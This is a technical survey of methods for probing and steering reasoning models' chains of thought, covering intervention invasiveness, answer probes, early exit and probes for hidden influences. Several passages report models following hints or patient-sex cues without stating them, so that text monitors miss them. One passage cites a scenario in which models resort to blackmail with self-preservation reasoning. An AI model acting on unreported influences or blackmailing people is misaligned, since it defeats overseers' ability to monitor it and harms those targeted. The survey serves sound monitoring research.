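# Reading and steering a language model's chain of thought at chosen points, and how much doing so disturbs the reasoning

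## Where a chain of thought can be read or changed, and what counts as invasive

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers can read or change the text of these steps. If they have the model's weights, they can also read or change its internal state, which is the set of numbers it computes while writing. They do this to find out what the model has already worked out, whether the written steps matter to the answer, and whether a small change can improve the reasoning. Reading the internal state partway through changes nothing, and restarting the model from the same point only produces another continuation that it could have written anyway. Stopping the model to make it answer at once, rewriting a sentence, and altering the internal state all move the model away from what it would otherwise have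 computed. A method's invasiveness is how far it moves the model, and findings from a very invasive method may be due more to the method than to how the model normally reasons.

### How the text gets written

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A number the model writes early in its chain of thought is therefore input to everything after it. A rollout is a continuation sampled from a given point through to the final answer. Because the draws are random, two rollouts from the same point can end in different answers.

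Within a single run, each token starts as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes through a stack of layers (48 of them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model that several studies use). The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. Layers add to this vector and never replace it, which is why researchers call the running total the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of layer ℓ on token i in two steps:

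$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Attention is the part that carries information from one token to another. Each layer has a number of attention heads running side by side, and each head turns the current token's vector into a query q, and the vector of every token up to and including the current one into a key k and a value v. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

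$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where d_k is the length of the key vectors. A token whose key fits the query well gets a large weight. After the last layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

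The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

Researchers read and change a model's activations with hooks, which are pieces of code attached to a layer or component. A hook runs whenever its component runs, and it can copy the output or alter it before the next component receives it. The *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) has one kind of hook for saving activations and another for setting them. The library in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) attaches hooks only to the components a researcher asks for and removes them afterwards.

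### Five operations at one point

An intervention point has a position in the text and, for internal methods, a site, which is a layer or a component such as one attention head. The operation is what the researcher does at that point. Suppose a model is asked how much change is left from 20 euros after buying four tickets at 3 euros each, and it writes, "Four tickets cost 4 × 3 = 12 euros. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 euros." The position could be the full stop after "12 euros".

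- Copy the activation. A hook at, say, layer 20 saves the vector at the full stop, and the model carries on as if nothing had happened. Someone can later train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from such vectors whether the answer will be 8.
- Force an answer. The researcher cuts the text at the full stop and appends words that leave room for nothing but a result. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a phrase beginning "Therefore, the final answer is", and sampled the completion 100 times at every sentence to get a distribution of answers.
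- Resample. The researcher keeps the text up to the full stop, throws away the rest and lets the model write many new continuations.
- Replace a sentence. The first sentence now gives the cost as 14 euros, and the model continues from there. It may answer 6, or it may catch the mistake and still answer 8.
- Add a vector. A hook at layer 20 changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour (a steering vector) and α sets the strength. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a hook of just this form, which can act on every token or on a chosen few. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found a direction for backtracking, and adding it made their models likelier to drop the current approach and try another.

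### Editing text and editing activations

Replacing the sentence and adding the vector may both turn an 8 into a 6, but they leave the model in different kinds of state. If the software recomputes the cache from the changed words onward, the text edit produces the same activations as processing the edited text from the start, even if that text is odd.

After an activation edit, there may be no prompt that would produce the resulting activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they can produce at a given layer form a countable set of points in a continuous space. Building on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely give different activations, the paper shows that adding a steering vector produces one of those points with probability zero. The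 proof covers random vectors and the usual kind of steering vector, which is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

The theorem concerns only exact matches between steered activations and those a prompt produces, so it doesn't show how much steering disturbs the model. A random change in the tenth decimal place would also prevent a match, and nobody would call that a serious disturbance. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work, though their experiments bear on it. On three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, none of them a reasoning model, they ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, which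 lay well away from anything a vocabulary token produced. Yet when they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt.

Later layers may also undo part of the displacement. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares natural activations with synthetic ones drawn to have the same mean and covariance. A simple threshold on how much the next layers lengthen or shorten the vector separated the two almost perfectly at the best layers (an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 across three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But as the synthetic vectors went through more layers, the model treated them more and more like natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. The separation test used random synthetic vectors, so we can only guess how strongly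 the same effect acts on a steered state in the middle of a long chain of thought.

How much an edit disturbs the model also depends on the path along which the activation is moved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports tests on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving an activation in a straight line made the model's probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Moving it along a curve fitted to natural activations shifted the probability through the days in order, and the outputs looked more like those of an unsteered model.

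A hook's effects persist in the cache after the hook is removed. Suppose the hook at layer 20 changes the vector at the full stop. From layer 21 upward, the keys and values for the full stop come from the altered vector, and the software stores them. The tokens of "The change is 20 − 12" attend to these entries, pick up some of the alteration and store entries of their own. The only way to clear the altered entries is to run the text through the model again with the hook off. Because stored entries don't update on their own, the method in *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026), which inserts extra tokens and refreshes their vectors at intervals, has to recompute those tokens' cache entries in all the layers above at each refresh. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) relies on this persistence. It edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has read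 the prompt, and the edit affects later tokens when they attend to those entries.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Latent Introspection*. They took a fixed first exchange between a user and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and added a vector for a concept such as "death" at layers 21 to 42 while the software built the cache for that exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with the injection and 0.8% without. The words were identical in both conditions, so only the cached entries can explain the difference.

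### Aspects of invasiveness

Ranking methods on one scale from least to most invasive would conflate the seven aspects listed in the table.

| Aspect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Read or write | Whether the method changes anything the model goes on to compute |
| Size | Length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation |
| Extent | Number of positions, layers and heads touched |
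| Plausibility | How likely the edited text is under the model's own distribution; for activations, how near they lie to natural ones |
| Persistence | How long the effect lasts after the last direct change |
| Off-target effects | Changes in abilities or behaviour that the researcher did not aim at |
| Notice | Whether the model reports the change or reacts to it |

Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, shows how much these measures can differ. In its smallest form, it adds a vector only at the last token of the prompt, so its extent in the text is minimal. Its persistence is high, because that single change could still affect whether the model put its final answer in a box or in plain text after all the reasoning in between. The method often had smaller off-target effects than steering every token, since general accuracy fell less. Zhu and Zhu cannot tell from their experiments whether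 the altered cache or the altered text carries the effect forward. Rebuilding the cache from the generated text without steering would separate the two.

Size and extent also trade against each other. If a researcher adds λv at a set S of positions, then by Zhu and Zhu's analysis a single addition at position j comes closest to the same output from an attention head when its strength is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

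With equal attention to 128 positions and λ = 0.1, the strength at one token is 12.8, so such a method makes a very large change at very few tokens. Changes can also be large in absolute terms. Venhoff and colleagues scale their vectors to the length of the mean activation, so adding one turns a perpendicular activation by about 45 degrees.

Attention suppression is also hard to rank by invasiveness, but for a different reason. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention from later tokens to one chosen sentence and measure the effect on the sentences that follow. This changes no words and adds no vector, but it affects every layer and head, and they warn that the method assumes the block does not make the model behave abnormally.

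*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms for the plausibility of a text edit. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. Most handwritten sentences are off-policy, because they put the model in a state it could have reached by itself but almost never would have. Forced answering has a milder form of this problem, because the model wrote the reasoning up to the cut but usually not the phrase that prompts an answer.

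### Measuring a change in the output

Most of these comparisons need a number for how much a distribution has moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when outcomes follow P. It is zero when the two distributions agree and never negative. Suppose unedited rollouts of the ticket problem give the answer 8 in 90% of cases and 6 in the rest, and an edit makes the split even. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the unedited distribution from the edited one is about 0.37. Swapping the two gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

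KL divergence also depends on which outcomes a study counts. Bogdan and colleagues compute it over final answers when they resample and over next tokens when they suppress attention. Venhoff and colleagues compute it over next tokens. A large shift in the next token may only mean that the model phrases the same step differently, so next-token values are not comparable with final-answer values.

### Present, used, reported

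Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Studies often don't distinguish between three claims relevant to faithfulness: that a piece of information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that it appears in the written reasoning.

It is easy to show that information is present in a model's activations. Wu and colleagues gave Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, sentences of the form "Sarah walked because she" and trained probes to read the pronoun's gender from its activations. The probes reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position. When the researchers instead searched for places where swapping the gender information would change the pronoun the model predicted, they found far fewer, so in most places where the probes could read the gender, it made no difference to the prediction.

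Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, and the model may use information that never appears in its chain of thought. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points, and for each they found a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They chose these cases by hand, so the cases show that unreported influence happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

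A chain of thought can also state a reason that has almost no effect on what the model does. In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning. They compared rollouts from which that content had disappeared entirely with rollouts that kept it, and measured a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003 between the models' final actions.

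In the ticket problem, a probe might find the 8 at the first full stop, before the model has written any subtraction. That would show that the answer is present early, but not whether the model later uses that 8 or recalculates it from the 12 in the text.

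## Probes that predict the answer before it is written

To find out whether the 8 is already there at the first full stop, a researcher needs many chains of thought from the same model. From each one they save an activation at a comparable place, such as the end of the first calculation, and label it with the answer the model went on to give. The simplest probe is linear. It has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each possible answer k, and it converts an activation h into probabilities:

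$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}{\sum_{m} \exp(w_m^\top h + b_m)}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights until it gives high probability to the recorded answers. Training usually penalizes large weights, because an activation holds thousands of numbers and a probe with that many inputs can easily fit a few hundred examples by coincidence. The researcher then tests the probe on questions left out of training.

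The probe works only on copied activations, so it doesn't change what the model writes. Researchers can also collect the activations afterwards by running the finished text through the model again.

A linear probe sees one token, which is enough if the researcher knows where to look. In a long chain of thought the useful token could be anywhere, so an attention probe looks at every token so far. It learns a query vector u that scores each token, averages the activations with weights based on those scores, and classifies the average. In its simplest form, at token t:

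$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(u^\top h_j)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(u^\top h_i)}, \qquad P(k \mid h_{1:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}_k\Big(w_k^\top \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_j h_j + b_k\Big)$$

This is much like one of the model's own attention heads, except that nothing it computes goes back into the model.

### Early answers to easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes to look for reasoning that continues after the model has in effect settled on an answer. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected version of a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The other, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

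They trained one probe per layer on MMLU responses cut off at random points, so that each probe would learn to find the answer wherever the text stopped. The label was the model's own final choice, right or wrong. They compared the probes with forced answering and with a monitor, both of which predicted that choice from the same partial text. The monitor was a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that was told to name the option the reasoning was heading for without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

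On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, well before the monitor could tell which option the text favoured. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the length of the reasoning, and averaged the difference between the slopes of two curves:

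| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means the monitor and the other method gained accuracy at the same rate. A large value on MMLU means the probe could read the answer almost from the start, while the monitor could identify it only later. The paper calls this performative reasoning, in which the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing steps that don't disclose it. The paper concludes that easy questions produce performative reasoning and hard questions produce genuine reasoning. This conclusion fits R1 very well but fits GPT-OSS less well, because GPT-OSS's gap on the hard questions is still about half of its gap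 on the easy ones.

The monitor in this comparison was instructed to prefer "N/A" when in doubt, so part of the MMLU gap may only reflect that instruction. The MMLU probes were also used on GPQA without further training, where they averaged 67.8% accuracy for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, so they may have missed answers that were present early. But forced answering needs no training and gave nearly the same pattern, so weak probes probably don't explain the difference between the two sets of questions.

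On R1's MMLU responses, the best attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy over all positions, while the best linear probe averaged 31.85%, barely above chance. Boppana and colleagues infer that not every token's activation contains the model's answer. The linear probes used settings tuned for the attention probes. Tuning them separately might have improved their accuracy somewhat, but is unlikely to have closed a 56-point gap.

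An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, and the paper takes this as evidence that the real probe reads out an answer and doesn't work one out for itself. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ 

a weak check, though, because random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions, so any probe trained on them will fail on the test set. A better check is to look at questions the model gets wrong, where a probe that solved the question for itself would tend to give the correct answer and not the model's.

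Probes were also less accurate on smaller models. Among models distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs), average accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.4% at 32 billion parameters to 55.4% at 1.5 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose mostly in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the view that a model that doesn't know a fact outright has to work it out in the text.

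The averages hide differences between individual responses, as two of R1's MMLU responses show. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% on the same option. When asked about the output of a line of Python 3 code, R1 first reasoned from the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and both the text and the probe switched answers, so a real change of answer can still follow a confident probe prediction.

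Boppana and colleagues also counted the reasoning steps that contained backtracking, a reconsideration or a stated realisation. In 215 of 522 R1 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. These responses had 2.0 such steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the rest, and GPT-OSS showed a similar difference (5.3 compared with 9.6). Phrases like "wait" are therefore more common where the answer is unsettled. But the researchers found no consistent timing between particular phrases and shifts in the probe's output. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts, but the pattern changed with the model, the questions and the size of the search window.

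### Answers that become readable late

On tasks that need step-by-step computation, probes find the answer only near the end of the chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a single token's activation through a small trained network and then through the model's own unembedding matrix. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks.

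In one task, Parity, the model has to determine whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. It goes through the digits one by one, and the probe predicts the final answer after each. For the specially trained model, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. Both results make sense if the models count in the text, since the last digit can always change the answer. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than chance on this task.

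On commonsense and knowledge questions, including MMLU, the probe picked up a signal within the first few tokens, as Boppana and colleagues' probes did. But its early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression and that the model has not worked out the reasoning in advance. Their probe reads only one token, however, which may explain some of the shortfall.

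They also found a shortcut that could be mistaken for planning. On Parity, early activations predicted the total length of the reasoning well, but that length is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the model has already processed. The prediction was much worse on Cycle, a task where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points in a graph.

A decision that requires no calculation can also become readable only late in the reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. They trained linear probes at four points in the reasoning and scored them by AUROC. The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. A classifier given only the conversation text scored 0.631, so the activations at those points added almost no predictive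 information beyond the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

Mendi and Bent interpret this as a decision that forms late. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the same kind of probe scored 0.997 at the prompt, so it can detect an early decision if there is one. But by the end of the reasoning the text has often stated the conclusion, and as they point out for a related experiment, a probe placed there may only recover what the model has just written. They used 196 examples in short, reconstructed conversations, but in full conversations they found a modest signal before the reasoning began.

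For mathematics and logic, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence of the chain of thought and recorded the model's confidence p_i after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to rise in one jump. The jump came after 43–68% of the chain of thought in that model, depending on the questions, and after only 13–23% in Google's gemma-4-26B. In the ticket problem, the jump would probably come at the sentence that calculates 20 − 12 = 8. A sharp jump may therefore mean only that the model has finished a calculation, and the text after it may be checking.

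Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal because these steps hardly change the answer the model gives when forced to answer. They caution that the steps might still have effects that forced answering cannot detect. They also find that the boundary's position depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The disagreement may come from the choice of examples, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where performative reasoning should be most common.

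The probes read activations at the ends of recent sentences and classify the model's state as having no guess, a temporary guess or its final guess. The labels come from forced answering, so the probes learn to predict what the model would output if interrupted. That might differ from the answer it is leaning towards while it can still continue.

### Stopping early on a probe's signal

If a probe detects that the answer has settled, software can stop the model there and save the compute needed to generate the remaining text, which is called early exit. Early exit intervenes in the reasoning as well as reading it, because it cuts off text the model would otherwise have written, and something has to supply an answer in place of that text.

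Boppana and colleagues stop the model once the probe is confident enough and use the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Their figures for R1 at specific thresholds are different. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, with 97% of the original accuracy kept in both cases. The saving depends on the threshold, and a threshold is only meaningful if the probe is calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. R1's probes were close to this on both sets of questions, but GPT-OSS's were overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

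Scalena and colleagues instead end the reasoning and have the model answer once the probe has classified k consecutive sentences as "final guess". Requiring several sentences avoids reacting to a single mistaken reading. With gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, k = 1 saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while k = 5 saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe did better than cutting every chain of thought at the same fixed percentage. But on logic puzzles the probe was not trained on, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. With Qwen3-14B, on the worst of the unfamiliar datasets, the probe fired before the boundary in 21% of cases.

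Xu and colleagues tried deciding at the very start whether to reason at all. They read the first five tokens of the chain of thought and computed the entropy of the probe's prediction over 20 possible answer tokens, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (no idea):

$$\bar{H}(p) = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i$$

If this fell below 0.1, they switched off the reasoning and let the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B then skipped its chain of thought on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions. The average over all tasks was only 2.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

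All of these methods need a probe that predicts well, regardless of why it does. Claiming that the model has already decided on its answer, however, requires knowing what the probe detects.

### The next name or the final answer

When a model compares candidate answers, it writes their names. Just before it writes a name, its activation must contain the information that later layers need to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe may score well by detecting the next word, whether or not the model has settled on an answer.

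In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) use a method they call emission-controlled probing to test whether a probe detects the model's final answer or only the candidate it is about to name. They train two probes of the same design at the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, when it has not yet named the right one. One probe predicts the candidate the model is about to name (M), and the other predicts its final answer (F). M and F can't be the same, so a probe that only detects the next name will do well on M and badly on F.

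The main test used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles whose surface features don't identify the right candidate. Qwen3.5-4B wrote its reasoning as ordinary text, with its built-in thinking mode off, and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. On the 353 correct responses with a suitable position, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time.

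Chance is different for the two probes. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had merely learned to rule out the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract the matching chance level from each accuracy, averaged over puzzles because K varies, and define the emission gap as the difference:

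$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}[1/(K-1)]\big] - \big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}[1/K]\big]$$

For Qwen3.5-4B the chance levels were 0.234 and 0.186:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

The published value is 0.696, with a 95% interval of 0.648 to 0.744. At that point, the probes could read little besides the next name. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.575.

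The probe could read the final answer only when the model was close to writing it. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, about chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. A researcher who probed only one token before the answer might take the high accuracy as a sign that the model had already settled on it.

A low score for F could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To test this, Han and colleagues added a known signal for the right candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. The probe reached 97.5% accuracy with the full signal and 31.7% with a tenth of it, so it could detect a fairly faint signal of that kind. But the model may represent its answer in some other way, which this experiment did not test.

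In another experiment in the same paper, the order reverses, and the final answer is easier to predict than the next option the model mentions. The researchers gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over the whole text so far. They tested the probe at every position where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. At one of the two layers they chose in advance, accuracy was 0.230 above the baseline for the next option and 0.628 above it for the final answer. The probe could also predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, which is good evidence that it was detecting the model's answer, not working out the correct one.

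This result supports the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU and shows that probes don't always read the next word. But the cause of the reversal is still unknown, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but their probes for the next name failed to train properly on DecisionDepth.

How much of the reasoning the probe reads is a plausible factor. In another test, they used a probe that read only the last 64 tokens of reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A quarter of the way through, it predicted the final answer with 29.4% accuracy, against 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe averaged 64.5% over all positions on a distilled model of the same size. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one probe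 may easily find an answer that another misses.

### What an answer probe can show

A good score on new questions shows that the activations up to that point contain enough information for this probe to predict the answer. Calling this a decision requires ruling out several simpler explanations, each with its own control.

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the words alone | Taking clues in the question for a decision by the model |
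| Predict the next candidate at the same position | Taking the next word for the final answer |
| Test on questions the model gets wrong | Crediting the model with an answer the probe worked out |
| Shuffle the labels | Overlooking regularities such as options that always come up in the same order |
| Choose the layer on separate data | Reporting the luckiest of many layers |
| Use AUROC when one outcome is rare | Rewarding a probe that always predicts the common outcome |
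| Plant a known signal, and check that training worked | Taking a failed probe for missing information |

Few studies apply all of these checks. Mendi and Bent chose their layers using only training data. They used AUROC because the right choice was to speak in only about 13% of cases, so a probe that always predicted silence would have been about 87% accurate. Boppana and colleagues report the best layer's accuracy on the test questions, which slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, but not by enough to matter when the score is 88% and chance is 28%. Han and colleagues did not count their test on the distilled model as support for their main result, because a probe trained on shuffled labels to predict the next option still scored 42.6%, where guessing would give 33.3%. That probe could beat chance because models tend to discuss the options in order.

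Even with every control in place, it takes an intervention to show that the model uses the information. In the first of two interventions, Han and colleagues pushed the layer-20 activation in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. As a check, they applied the push just before the model wrote its final answer, where it should have had an obvious effect, but it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusion from this intervention about whether the model uses the information.

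They then replaced the whole layer-20 activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named a second. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is roughly what one would expect, since the activation just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. The next name may have little bearing on the final answer in these puzzles, but the experiment was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

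## Reading activations for hidden influences and later behaviour

A chain of thought can also leave out influences other than hints. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models diagnosed medical cases that were hard enough to require written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly shifted the diagnoses, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this, so a monitor that reads only the text has little chance of detecting it.

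An influence that doesn't pass through the text has to pass through the activations, so a probe might find it there. But a probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while a monitor that reads the text usually gets only instructions. A probe may therefore outperform a monitor because of its training rather than its access to the activations. The fairest comparison is with a classifier trained on the text with the same labels.

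### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can tell whether a hint changed an answer by asking the same question without the hint. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) did this with three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked each question once without a hint and once per answer option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an XML tag naming the correct choice, or an earlier answer they had placed in the model's own turn.

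They call a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer despite the hint. They used a keyword filter to drop every chain of thought that mentioned the hint, and trained probes on the rest.

Their probe, a Recursive Feature Machine, is not linear. It classifies a new activation x by its similarity to each training activation x′:

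$$K_M(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts. After fitting a predictor f, the method updates M from the predictor's gradients, so that directions with a large effect on the prediction count for more in the next round:

$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

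Ten rounds of this gave better results than linear probes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared how well the probes and GPT-5-nano, a small monitor model, separated motivated from aligned responses. The monitor received the hinted prompt, the whole chain of thought, the answer and a description of how the hint worked. At the end of the reasoning, the probe did clearly better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor with the full text. When resistant responses were also included, the early probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

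With this design, a monitor that can solve the question can often tell aligned cases from motivated ones without finding any sign of influence. In aligned cases the hint matches the model's own answer, which is often correct, and in motivated cases it points to a different one. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues had the same problem when designing their own hint test. When they allowed wrong hints, monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right. A stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano might therefore have closed much of the gap. The probe may use a similar shortcut, by detecting whether the model already favours the hinted option.

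The labels also depend on a single answer to each prompt. If a model is nearly undecided, a small change in wording could change its answer, and this design would count some of those switches as motivated.

In a separate test, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which option the hint pointed to. For Qwen on MMLU questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell to nearly the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But accuracy at the end was also high when the model had not followed the hint, so being able to read the hint there doesn't show that the model used it. The dip in the middle also doesn't show that the model had lost the hint, because these probes read one token at a time and later tokens can still attend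 to the prompt.

More capable models also follow hints without saying so. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a replication posted on a forum, gpt-oss-120b silently followed a simple hint 3 percentage points more often than it chose the same option without the hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points. Models followed complex hints hardly more often than the baseline. Results from simple hints like Mirtaheri and Belkin's may therefore not carry over to influences that take more work to use.

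### Predicting unsafe responses

A model's reasoning may note that a harmful request is illegal and still end in detailed instructions. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether activations predict the outcome better than the text of the reasoning does. They used open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the s1.1 series, which had learned to reason from 1,000 science and mathematics examples. Such training tends to weaken a model's refusals.

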